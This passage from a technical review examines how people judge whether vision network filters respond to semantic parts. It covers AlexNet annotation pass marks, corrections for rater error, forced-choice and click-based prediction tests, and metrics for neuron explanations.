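P(\text{pass})=\sum_{k=7}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}.
$$

The second row of the table gives this probability for four values of $p$. The other rows give it for pass marks of six and eight, and for the rule of Zhou and colleagues, who required more than 45 fitting images out of 60.

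| Pass mark | $p=0.3$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.7$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| 46 of 60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

The experts' rule works well for clear cases. A filter that shows the part in 90% of its top images almost always passes, and one that shows it in 30% almost never does. In between, the outcome depends heavily on which photographs are in the dataset. About one in six filters with $p=0.5$ would pass, as would about two in three with $p=0.7$. Lowering the pass mark from seven images to six would raise the share passing at $p=0.7$ to 85%, and raising it to eight would reduce that share to 38%. If many of AlexNet's filters are of this intermediate kind, the 7% figure depends heavily on the pass mark. The paper gives no results for other pass marks, and the annotators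 did not record how many of the ten images showed the concept.

A filter's top images are its ten strongest responses out of many, so they are not independent draws, and several may be nearly identical. In the extreme case of five pairs of near-duplicates, a filter needs at least four of the five pairs to pass. Its probability of passing then rises from 0.01 to 0.03 at $p=0.3$ and falls from 0.99 to 0.92 at $p=0.9$. Resemblance between images therefore makes the test worse at separating good filters from bad ones.

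The annotator also chooses the concept after seeing the images. Suppose a filter highlights a wheel, a window or a headlight, each with probability 0.3, and something else the rest of the time. The probability that it highlights the wheel in at least seven of the ten images is about 1%, but the probability that it highlights any one of the three parts that often is about 3%. Even a careful annotator would then report a part detector, though the filter would be unlikely to pass the same test on ten new images. This coincidence is more likely for objects with more parts.

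Automatic tests also depend on their thresholds. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports that changing the required overlap changes how many units in each network count as detectors, but not how the networks rank. A somewhat arbitrary threshold is therefore good enough for comparing networks, but not for stating what fraction of one network's filters respond to parts.

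### Correcting for rater error

Raters can also misjudge a panel. A rater's sensitivity $s$ is the probability of answering "semantic part" when the filter does respond to one, and the false-positive rate $f$ is the probability of giving this answer when it does not. If the true share of part filters is $t$, the expected share of "semantic part" answers is

$$
q = t\,s+(1-t)\,f,
$$

which is the relation that Gwet uses to model how often a rater reports a trait. Solving it for $t$ gives the corrected share:

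$$
t=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.
$$

With 3% false positives and 90% sensitivity, the observed 7% becomes (0.07 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or 4.6%. Other error rates give quite different results:

| False-positive rate | True share if sensitivity is 90% | True share if sensitivity is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8% | 11.7% |
| 1% | 6.7% | 10.2% |
| 3% | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 3.6% |

Even a small false-positive rate can inflate the estimate substantially, because filters without a part are so much more common than filters with one. With a false-positive rate of 3% and a sensitivity of 90%, about two in five "semantic part" answers would be wrong, or roughly seven of the 18 part filters in a typical class. Low sensitivity has the opposite effect. Annotators who saw only coarse highlighting could easily have missed small parts, so the true share could also be above 7%.

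The missing figure for specific agreement would help, but a low value would show only that the annotators made errors, not whether 7% is too high or too low. Suppose the two annotators had the same error rates and made their mistakes independently. With 3% false positives and 90% sensitivity, their specific agreement on "semantic part" would be about 54%, compared with 90% if they had the same sensitivity and no false positives. However, 54% could also result from annotators who never gave a false positive but missed almost half of the part filters, in which case the true share would be 13%. Random panels mixed in with the real ones would measure the false-positive rate directly.

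When several people judge each unit, one can sometimes estimate both error rates from their answers. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, 21.7% of answers about the fifth layer's synthetic pictures were "yes", but only 4.3% of units received at least 80% "yes" answers. For the output layer, 71.2% of answers were "yes".

Suppose recognisable fifth-layer units are as easy to recognise as output units, and all other units share one false-positive rate. With five participants per unit, a recognisable unit would get at least four "yes" answers with probability 0.55. The two fifth-layer results then give two equations:

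$$
0.217=0.712\,t+(1-t)f,\qquad 0.043=0.55\,t+(1-t)\left(5f^4(1-f)+f^5\right).
$$

The solution is roughly $t=0.07$ and $f=0.18$, so about 7% of the layer's units would have a recognisable object, and participants would say "yes" to almost one in five of the other panels. The assumptions are crude, since some panels are surely more suggestive than others, but the estimate shows that a single person's "yes" can be weak evidence when most units have nothing to recognise. The estimate comes from volunteers looking at strange synthetic pictures, so one cannot apply it to experts looking at photographs, but it suggests that a false-positive rate of 3% is a modest assumption.

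### Counting each filter once

The 7% is an average over object classes, so its denominator is the 4,096 pairs of filter and class, not the 256 filters. Eighteen part filters in each of 16 classes make about 288 pairs. These pairs could involve very different numbers of filters:

- If the same 18 filters responded to parts in every class, the share of filters that respond to a part in at least one class would also be 7%.
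- If the classes shared as few filters as possible, the 288 pairs would be enough to include all 256 filters, and the share would be 100%.
- If responding to a part in one class had no bearing on other classes, the share would be $1-0.93^{16}$, or 69%.

Gonzalez-Garcia's thesis gives the actual number, 131 filters, which is 51%. The same answers therefore support saying both that 7% of filters respond to parts in an average class and that half of all filters respond to a part in at least one class. The 7% figure is the better guide to what a filter does on photographs of a single class, such as cows, while the 51% figure is closer to what most people would understand by "the share of filters that respond to parts".

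If the classes were independent, there would be about 176 different part filters in total, so classes share part filters more than chance would produce. This is some evidence that the "semantic part" answers reflect real properties of the filters, since purely random mistakes would fall on a different set of filters in each class. The filters that contribute most to recognising a class are shared hardly more than chance would produce. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found about nine of these per class and 105 different ones in total, compared with about 112 if the classes were independent.

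The count of 131 is much more vulnerable to mistakes than the 7%, because each filter has 16 chances to receive a wrong "yes". With a false-positive rate of 3% per question and independent mistakes, the probability of at least one wrong "yes" is $1-0.97^{16}$, or 39%. Annotators would then credit about 99 of the layer's filters with responding to a part even if none did. Correcting the 51% for these errors, again assuming 90% sensitivity, leaves between 21% and 23% of filters. The same correction lowers the average per class only from 7% to 4.6%. The inflation would be smaller if mistakes clustered on particular filters, for instance because their highlighting looks tidy in every class.

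Dividing by fewer filters also changes the fraction. The annotators named a concept of any kind for about 20% of filters in an average class, and for roughly a third of these the concept was a part. Among the nine or so filters that contribute most to recognising a class, 40% respond to a part. All of these percentages come from the same set of answers, so anyone reporting filter coverage needs to specify which filters they count, and whether they count each filter once or once per class.

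### Why the same layer gives 4%, 20%, 60% and 76%

Four studies asked people what AlexNet's fifth-layer filters respond to, and their headline results range from 4% to 76%. The lowest figure is the 4.3% from *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' annotators named some concept for 20%. Zhou and colleagues found a clear theme for about 60% of units in each layer, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* gives 76%. The studies differ in almost every respect:

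| | 4% | 20% | 60% | 76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 100 synthetic pictures | 10 photographs of one object class | 60 photographs from a mixed pool of about 200,000 | Patches from top photographs |
| Can raters say "no"? | Yes | Yes | No, but they can mark misfits | Yes, to a ready-made phrase |
| Pass mark | 80% of participants | 7 of 10 images | More than 45 of 60 images | New raters accept the phrase |
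| Concepts allowed | Objects, animals, places | Any | Any | Any |
| Raters | Paid volunteers | One expert per question | Crowd workers | Crowd workers |
| Network trained on | Objects | Objects, then object detection | Objects or scenes | Scenes |

The fraction also depends on which images are pooled together. A filter for dogs' faces has little to respond to in photographs of buses or bottles. When experts judge it separately for 16 classes, they answer "yes" for dogs, perhaps also for cats, and "no" for most of the rest, so it adds only one or two sixteenths of a filter to the average. In a mixed pool, its top images are probably all dogs, and it counts as a whole filter. This could explain most of the gap between 20% and 60%. When each filter is counted once, 51% of the experts' filters responded to a part in at least one class, and the share that responded to any kind of concept must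 be at least as high.

Using synthetic rather than real images probably lowers the fraction, but correcting for this with the output layer's results gives only about 7%, still far below the fractions in the other studies. The correction is a guess, because none of the four studies showed the same raters both real and synthetic images for the same filters.

Zhou and colleagues' workers had to give every unit a theme, and a broad theme made it easier for the unit to pass. The AlexNet experts could answer "no", which was also the quickest answer because only a "yes" required them to type a name. They had 2,304 questions to answer, so this may have led them to answer "no" in some doubtful cases. The raters who produced the 76% figure had the opposite incentive, if any, because they only had to accept words that someone else had already chosen.

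**Threshold.** The required share of fitting images cannot explain why Zhou and colleagues' figure is higher than the experts', because Zhou and colleagues' rule is stricter. A filter with $p=0.7$ passes it with probability 0.16, compared with 0.65 for the experts' rule of seven out of ten. For the synthetic pictures, the threshold applies to people instead of images. Requiring at least four in five participants to agree gives 4.3%, whereas 21.7% of individual answers were "yes". The 21.7% is the figure to compare with the experts' 20%, which comes almost entirely from questions that one person answered. The two are very close, although the tasks allowed different concepts and probably led to different kinds of mistakes.

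**Admissible concepts.** Of the 194 units behind the 76%, 114 responded to whole objects and 21 to scenes. The experts' protocol largely excluded both, because every photograph in a panel showed the same kind of object, cropped to its bounding box. If all ten photographs show cars, "car" is not a useful description of what the filter picks out. Excluding objects and scenes leaves 59 units, or 23% of the layer, again close to the experts' 20%. The image pool and the list of concepts could therefore each explain much of the difference between the experts and the crowd workers, but we can't tell from the published numbers which matters more.

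The restriction to objects, animals and places explains less of the low 4.3% figure. Units for objects and scenes make up 53% of the layer in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, so most of the gap must come from something else, such as the synthetic pictures, the stricter agreement rule or the network's training.

The 60% and 76% figures come closest to comparing raters, because the second study reused the first one's descriptions. But the task changed too, from marking misfits to accepting a phrase. Zhou and colleagues also give 60% as a round number for every layer, whereas the second study reports 59%, 49%, 64%, 67% and 76% for layers one to five, and 64% for all units together. Some of the 16-point gap may therefore reflect rounding.

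The evidence is best for the effect of the training task, because Zhou and colleagues used one protocol for their object-trained and scene-trained networks. Their rough figure of 60% covers both. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* uses an automatic test to compare many more training tasks. AlexNets trained on scenes had the largest number of distinct detectors. Networks that learned without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey images had almost no colour detectors. Repeating the training from a different random start changed the totals very little, so chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the gap between 4% and 76%.

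The same study followed individual filters while a network trained on objects learned to recognise scenes instead. Only 139 of the 256 fifth-layer filters kept their concept. One that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls. An AlexNet filter's label therefore may not hold after further training, even if the overall share of nameable filters stays similar.

The four studies isolate only one of the seven factors, the training task. The two figures for the synthetic pictures also give partial evidence about the threshold. None of the studies varies the image pool, the kind of image, the "no" option, the allowed concepts or the type of rater while keeping everything else the same. Some of these experiments would be quick, since one person spending half a minute per panel could judge a whole layer of 256 filters in a little over two hours. For example, one group could do Zhou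 and colleagues' original task while another did it with an added button for "these images have nothing in common". The difference between the two groups' results would measure the effect of that option alone.

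## Tests of whether people can predict a filter's response

All the counts so far depend on someone typing a name or accepting one, and there is no known correct name to check it against. An annotator who writes "wheel" for a filter that responds to any dark, round shape never learns of the mistake. Some researchers therefore ask people to predict whether a filter will respond strongly to a photograph they haven't seen before, then check the prediction against the filter's activation. Participants don't have to name anything, so this kind of test works for a door-handle filter even if no dataset has a label for handles.

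### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, were the first to test people's predictions for filters inside a network rather than for its final answers. They used GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014, also known as Inception V1. In the standard version, a trial went as follows:

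1. The participant saw nine reference images with very high activations on one side of the screen, and nine with very low activations on the other.
2. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from each extreme.
3. The participant chose the one they expected to activate the filter strongly, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3.
4. The screen showed the correct answer.

The researchers made the choice easy because they wanted an upper limit on how much the reference images can help. Of 50,000 photographs ranked by how strongly they activated the filter, one of the two shown came between 91st and 110th, and the other was among the 20 lowest.

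Ten participants, tested on 45 filters, chose correctly between two new photographs 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic. With no reference images they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they could not reliably choose correctly from the two new photographs alone.

A further experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and laypeople, although so few participants could have revealed only a large difference. Filters that looked especially interpretable were not significantly easier to predict than randomly chosen ones. The number of reference images mattered more, with accuracy at 73% for a single strongly activating photograph and 91% for nine photographs from each extreme of activation.

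When Borowski and colleagues looked at individual filters, the easy ones seemed to respond to clear object parts or shapes. The difficult ones often had varied reference images or no recognisable concept. But the researchers were often surprised that participants had found the correct photograph, and could not explain how they had done it. Three participants said that the images with low activations had played an important role in their decisions, which may help explain their success.

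### Nine networks and harder photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the test to nine networks and 767 units. They collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 76,000 of the responses passed all quality checks. Thirty people judged each unit.

With photographs as references, people predicted correctly about 80% of the time for every network. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from one million to 400 million images, but units were no easier to predict in larger networks or in those trained on more images. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, scored slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and the researchers considered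 only gaps of at least ten percentage points relevant in practice. The study is three years old and doesn't cover newer vision models.

The results for single units are much less certain than the averages. If people's true accuracy for a unit is 80%, the 95% margin of error with 30 answers is about 14 percentage points. If everyone guessed, a unit would get at least 20 of 30 answers right about 5% of the time. A count of "predictable units" would therefore depend on the pass mark, as the count of part filters does.

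Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the test on two of the networks with less extreme photographs. In the first of these harder versions, the photograph to find still activated the unit more strongly than 99% of all photographs did, but accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic references it was close to chance. Units that were easy in the original version did not necessarily stay easy. The 80% figure therefore measures how well people can separate a unit's extremes, and is little evidence of how well they understand its ordinary responses.

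### Image similarity in place of raters

GoogLeNet has about 7,000 units, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing them all would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000. A program could do the same task by choosing the new photograph that looks more like the strongly activating references.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tried this with LPIPS, a similarity measure that compares two images by the activations they produce in a trained network, here AlexNet. They checked whether LPIPS selected the same photographs as people did for units in the convolutional network ResNet-50. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement reached 0.71 in the earlier layers but was lower in the later ones, where one would expect more part filters.

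A later score, from Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, tracks people much better. It uses DreamSim, a similarity measure trained to match human judgements of which images look alike. For a new photograph $q$, let $s^+(q)$ be its average similarity to the strongly activating references and $s^-(q)$ its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If $q_1$ is the correct photograph and $q_2$ the wrong one, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

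$$
p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\,\big[(s^+(q_1)-s^-(q_1))-(s^+(q_2)-s^-(q_2))\big]\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.
$$

A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of photographs. The paper gives $\alpha$ as 0.16. The researchers presumably divide by this number, because similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by it could not produce a score above about 0.65, and some units score 0.99. If the correct photograph has similarities of 0.60 and 0.30 to the two sets of references, and the wrong one has 0.35 and 0.45, the term in square brackets is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, and $p = \sigma(0.40/0.16) \approx 0.92$.

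Across the units from the 2023 study, this score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80. Because each unit had about 30 human answers, even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.82. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then used the score to pick units that nobody had tested, taking the 42 highest-scoring and the 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks. They recruited 236 people, whose accuracy was close to the predicted values: 0.99 for the easy units, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the hard ones. This is strong evidence for the score, because the predictions came before the human data.

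DreamSim compares whole photographs and receives no information about where the unit responds, yet it predicts people's accuracy about as well as the data allow. This suggests that people may also be choosing by overall resemblance, without working out which region matters. For a door-handle filter, they could choose correctly just by noticing that the strongly activating photographs all show cars.

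Automatic scores are less reliable for the features of sparse autoencoders. For these features, Chiaburu and colleagues, whose caption-based rater predicted activations for branches and water, compared their score with six established metrics. The metrics did not correlate with one another or with the caption-based score. One of the six measures how similar a feature's activating images are, much as Klindt and colleagues' method does.

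### Correct answers from uninformative images

In a trial with two options, a participant can also find the correct photograph by ruling out the wrong one. Suppose the weakly activating references include several pictures of corn, and one of the new photographs shows corn. The participant can reject it and choose the other without knowing what the unit responds to.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues measured how much this strategy helps. They took units from two of the networks in the 2023 study, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, at position 25,000 of 50,000. People who relied only on knowing what activates the unit should then score 50%.

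| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | 58.1–62.0% | 51.3–55.9% |
| Participants in the control | 62 | 46 |
| Gain from informative references (percentage points) | 23.0 | 26.4 |

Both control results are significantly above 50%, and they differ between the networks. ResNet-50 seemed easier to predict in the original study, but ViT-B/32 scores higher once each network's baseline is subtracted. Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores from this task cannot be compared across networks.

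The control clearly supports that conclusion, but the reversed ranking is less secure. If one treats all responses as independent, ViT-B/32's lead of 3.4 points has a margin of error of nearly four points. The reversal also depends on subtraction being the right correction. Suppose instead that participants recognise the feature in a share $k$ of trials, and in the rest fall back on elimination, which works with probability $b$. Their accuracy $A$ is then

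$$
A=k+(1-k)\,b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{A-b}{1-b},
$$

which has the same form as kappa. This gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, practically a tie.

On this model, people recognised the feature in fewer than six trials out of ten, although they answered about eight correctly. Nobody has run the control on GoogLeNet, so it is unclear how much of Borowski and colleagues' 92% comes from elimination. Their condition without references does not answer this, because participants had no weakly activating images to help them rule anything out. The automatic score has the same weakness as the human task, since $s^-$ rewards the correct photograph for being unlike the weakly activating references.

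### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that participants cannot solve by ruling out an option. They also stopped testing individual neurons. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), an earlier study of convolutional networks, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues had found that using neurons can hide differences between models. The new study tests features that sparse autoencoders extracted from the last layer of six vision transformers. These are not convolutional filters, so the results do not directly measure how many filters respond to parts.

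For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps of where it responded. In one task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. In the other, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis includes about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the quality checks.

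To score a click, the researchers looked up the heatmap's value at that point and calculated $r$, the share of the photograph's pixels with a value no higher than this. They did the same for the heatmap's average value, which gives $r_\mu$. The score is

$$
s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{r}{r_\mu} & \text{if } r<r_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{r-r_\mu}{1-r_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

A click on the strongest point scores 1, and a click on a point of average strength scores 0.5. If a feature responds in one small region, perhaps 80% of the pixels are below the average, so $r_\mu=0.8$. A click on a point stronger than 90% of the pixels ($r=0.9$) then scores 0.75.

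Uniformly random clicks would average $0.75-0.5\,r_\mu$, or 0.35 in this example, rather than the 0.5 that Colin and colleagues call the chance level. The scale is therefore stricter for features with small, concentrated responses. But participants don't click at random. Someone who understands nothing about a feature would probably click on the main object, which may well be where the feature responds. The paper has no control with uninformative explanations for this task, so we don't know how well such a person would score.

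The descriptions were scored for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity between a description and small crops around the feature's strongest responses, as measured by CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Descriptions of the wrong feature have an average plausibility of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity in meaning between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

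The crops help CLIP distinguish parts from whole objects. In one example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" scored the same when CLIP received whole photographs, but "stingray's bulging eyes" scored higher with crops.

| Model | Click score (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
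| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The two ViT models were trained on labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which were trained on images alone or on images with text and are used as a basis for many tasks. All four scored below ViT-B, the ViT model that matches them in size, on clicks, plausibility and agreement.

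The size of the gap depends on the heatmap method. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, ViT-B got 73.8, DINOv3 72.4 and CLIP 72.2, so ViT-B's lead over the other two fell from about six points to less than two. DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed well behind. The evidence that people find DINOv2 and SigLIP harder to predict is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they find foundation models in general harder to predict.

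Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a feature. DINOv2 received the highest confidence ratings although it had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement. Overall, confidence had a correlation of only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. In the 2023 forced-choice study, however, confident answers were more often correct for almost all networks when the references were photographs. Participants in that study chose between two photographs instead of describing a feature. They also learned the correct answer after every trial, which may have helped them judge their own accuracy.

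This weak link matters for naming experiments that treat raters' confidence as a sign of quality. When raters disagreed about a unit, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* kept the phrase from the most confident one. The new results suggest this rule may be only slightly better than picking a phrase at random.

Features that responded in small regions were easier to understand. Across the six models, the average concentration of the heatmaps correlated with the click score (0.91) and with plausibility (0.99). This fits the idea that a feature for an ear or a wheel is easier to grasp than one that responds to half the scene, but six models are a small sample. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar pattern among individual units in their 2023 data and found no reliable relationship. Perhaps location mattered less in their task because participants could succeed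 without knowing where the unit responds.

Colin and colleagues collected only about one to three clicks for each of almost 6,000 features. This is a sensible way to estimate how predictable a model's features are on average, but it provides too few clicks per feature to decide whether any particular one is predictable.

### Predictable filters that do not respond to parts

Researchers can check the name an annotator chooses for a filter by testing whether it helps other people predict the filter's response. For example, they could give the name "wheel" to people who have never seen the filter's top images, and ask them which of two new photographs activates the filter more. If people do no better than guessing, the name is wrong or too vague, even if many raters accepted it.

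A correct prediction does not show that a filter responds to a part. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel applied their automatic score to a ResNet-50 before any training, when it could not have learned about objects or their parts. The average score was already above chance, apparently because many units responded to particular colours. It rose to about 0.93 after the first of 100 passes through the training images, then declined as the network became better at recognising objects. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as one for blue, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to understand. If they are right, a network can become less predictable as it acquires part filters.

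The table below compares the AlexNet experts' question with the forced-choice task for some filters. The entries are the outcomes expected if each filter responds consistently, not measurements.

| What the filter responds to | Likely expert answer | Likely forced-choice result |
|---|---|---|
| Door handles | Semantic part | Correct, by choosing the car |
| Whole cars | Not a part | Correct, by choosing the car |
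| Blue areas | Something else | Correct, by choosing the bluer photograph |
| The area between a dog's eyes and nose | Something else | Correct, by choosing the dog |
| Wheels, legs and paws | Semantic part, with a different name in each class | Correct, if the references include all three |

All five filters would pass the forced-choice test, so the share of filters that pass could be far higher than the share that respond to parts. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) describe the same ambiguity. The top photographs for a unit that responds to feathers would probably show birds, so it would be hard to tell whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beak, the claws or the sky behind the birds. A participant who thinks the unit responds to birds would make the same choices as one who thinks it responds to feathers.

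The click task comes closer to testing for parts, because someone who clicks on a car's roof will score badly if the feature responds to the handle. But we can't tell from an accurate click what the participant had in mind, and the heatmaps may be too coarse to separate a handle from the surrounding door.

A forced-choice test could distinguish these possibilities if both new photographs showed the same kind of object. For a suspected door-handle filter, they could be two pictures of the same car, one with the handles digitally removed. Looking for a car would then not help participants choose between them. The network's activations would show whether removing the handles lowers the filter's response.

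## Whether a concept fits the full range of a filter's responses

The AlexNet annotators answered "yes" for a filter and a class after seeing only the ten photographs with the strongest responses. The same filter may respond almost as strongly to many other things, or fail to respond to most instances of the part. In either case, calling it a "wheel" filter would mislead anyone who takes that to mean it responds to wheels and little else. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) raises a similar objection to programs that name units, arguing that many of them propose a concept without being able to establish whether the neuron encodes it.

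### A unit for Monarch butterflies

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale and colleagues recorded how AlexNet's units respond to 721,536 photographs that the network classifies correctly. One unit in the first fully connected layer looks like a butterfly detector because 59 of its 60 strongest responses are to Monarch butterflies. It would easily pass Zhou and colleagues' 60-image test.

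However, the collection contains 1,241 Monarchs, so the top 60 images include only about 5% of them. Another 72 Monarchs do not activate the unit at all, and the others fall everywhere in between. To catch more Monarchs, one has to lower the threshold above which the unit counts as firing, and this also lets in other images. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest informedness:

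$$
\text{informedness}=\text{recall}+\text{specificity}-1
$$

Informedness is recall plus specificity minus 1, where recall is the share of Monarchs above the threshold and specificity is the share of all other images below it. A perfect detector has an informedness of 1. A unit that responds to Monarchs no differently from other images has an informedness of about 0. For example, if half of all images exceed the threshold, its informedness is about 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.

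The butterfly unit reaches 0.82, which sounds good. Yet Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above this threshold show something other than a Monarch. The reason is that other images outnumber Monarchs by 580 to 1. If recall is 92% and specificity 90%, for example, about 1,140 Monarchs exceed the threshold, but so do 72,000 other images, or 98.4% of the total. (Since 72 Monarchs have zero activation, an informedness of 0.82 allows at most about 98.7%, so the published figure seems slightly too high.)

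Among the units Gale and colleagues tested in AlexNet's last three hidden layers, the lowest such share was 96%. They conclude that none of these units is an object detector.

That conclusion holds for a strict meaning of "detector", but the percentages partly reflect how rare each class is. At 90% recall, the unit would need a specificity of about 99.8% for half of the images above the threshold to be Monarchs. Informedness gives the two error rates equal weight however rare the class is, so the threshold that maximizes it produces many false alarms. The class labels are also a harsh standard. If the unit responds to orange and black wing patterns, it should also respond to similar butterflies, but each of those responses counts as an error. Gale and colleagues suggest that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

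### Weak responses as evidence

A unit can be a poor detector and still carry useful information. In the example with 92% recall and 90% specificity, a response above the threshold multiplies the odds of a Monarch by 9.2. Three such units with independent errors would multiply the odds by almost 800, enough to outweigh the odds of 580 to 1 against a Monarch. Real units' errors are not independent, so a network would need more than three, but later layers receive input from many units at once. Only 72 of the 596,734 images with zero activation are Monarchs, so a zero activation is also informative, lowering the odds of a Monarch by a factor of about 14.

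Gale and colleagues found the same mixture in newer networks. One unit in VGG-16 had an average activation of 158 for buses and 15 for everything else, but only 53 of its 100 strongest images were buses. Since buses made up 0.3% of the test images, a strong response from this unit is good evidence of a bus, but not proof.

It is less clear how much a network uses the weaker responses. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) argue that a description based only on the highest activations is incomplete. Their method divides a neuron's activations into several ranges and searches for a description of each. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) applies this method and reports that masking lower ranges changes the network's predictions about as much as masking the highest.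 If the network recognised concepts by the highest activations alone, masking those should have had a larger effect.

Some ranges, however, received descriptions, such as "sky or blue", that were the same for most neurons. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* treats these activations as unspecialised and less important than the others. A filter's weak responses may therefore matter to the network yet be unrelated to the concept that people see in its top images.

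If we accept graded evidence, "this filter responds to wheels" means only that a response makes it more likely that the image contains a wheel. Many more filters would fit that description than would count as wheel detectors.

### What ratings of top images leave out

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, describe most existing tests in a common notation. For a unit $k$, a concept $t$ and images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, they define two lists of numbers:

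$$
a_k=\big(f_k(x_1),\dots,f_k(x_n)\big),\qquad c_t=\big(P(t\mid x_1),\dots,P(t\mid x_n)\big).
$$

The activation vector $a_k$ contains the unit's response to each image. The concept vector $c_t$ contains the probability that each image shows the concept, for instance the share of raters who say so. A function $B$ turns both into zeros and ones. It sets the highest activations, such as the top 5%, to 1, and does the same for concept values of at least 0.5. Rating a unit's top images then measures

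$$
\frac{B(a_k)\cdot B(c_t)}{\lVert B(a_k)\rVert_1},
$$

the number of activating images that show the concept, divided by the number of activating images. Images that do not activate the unit have no effect on the result, even if all of them show the concept.

Oikarinen and colleagues call this fraction recall, while Zhou and colleagues call it precision. Both terms are correct. Oikarinen and colleagues use the concept to predict whether the unit fires, so the unit's response is the ground truth. Zhou and colleagues use the unit to detect the concept, so the concept's presence is the ground truth. When the unit is treated as a detector, rating its top images measures precision but not recall, which is the share of the concept's instances that activate the unit.

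A small example from the paper illustrates the problem. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit fires for the first three. The table uses the detector's terms:

| Proposed name | Precision (their "recall") | Recall (their "precision") | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

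Someone who sees only the top three images cannot tell whether "pet" or "animal" is the better name, because both have perfect precision. The same could happen with parts. If a filter responds only to wheels with thin spokes, "wheel" fits every top image but is too broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for any measure of how well a name fits. The missing-labels test randomly removes half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of labels by adding new ones to random images, which makes the concept too broad. A good measure should give the altered concept a lower score than the original. The next table shows the share of units for which the score fell, averaged over several vision and language models.

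| Measure | Score falls with missing labels | Score falls with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (rating top images) | 99% | 0% |
| Recall | 46% | 100% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation, top and random images only | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, all images | 99% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |

Precision can never fall in the extra-labels test, because extra labels can only add matches. Of the 18 measures, only correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision–recall curve passed both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly the same results when, instead of adding random labels, they broadened concepts to real categories, such as replacing a species with a larger group.

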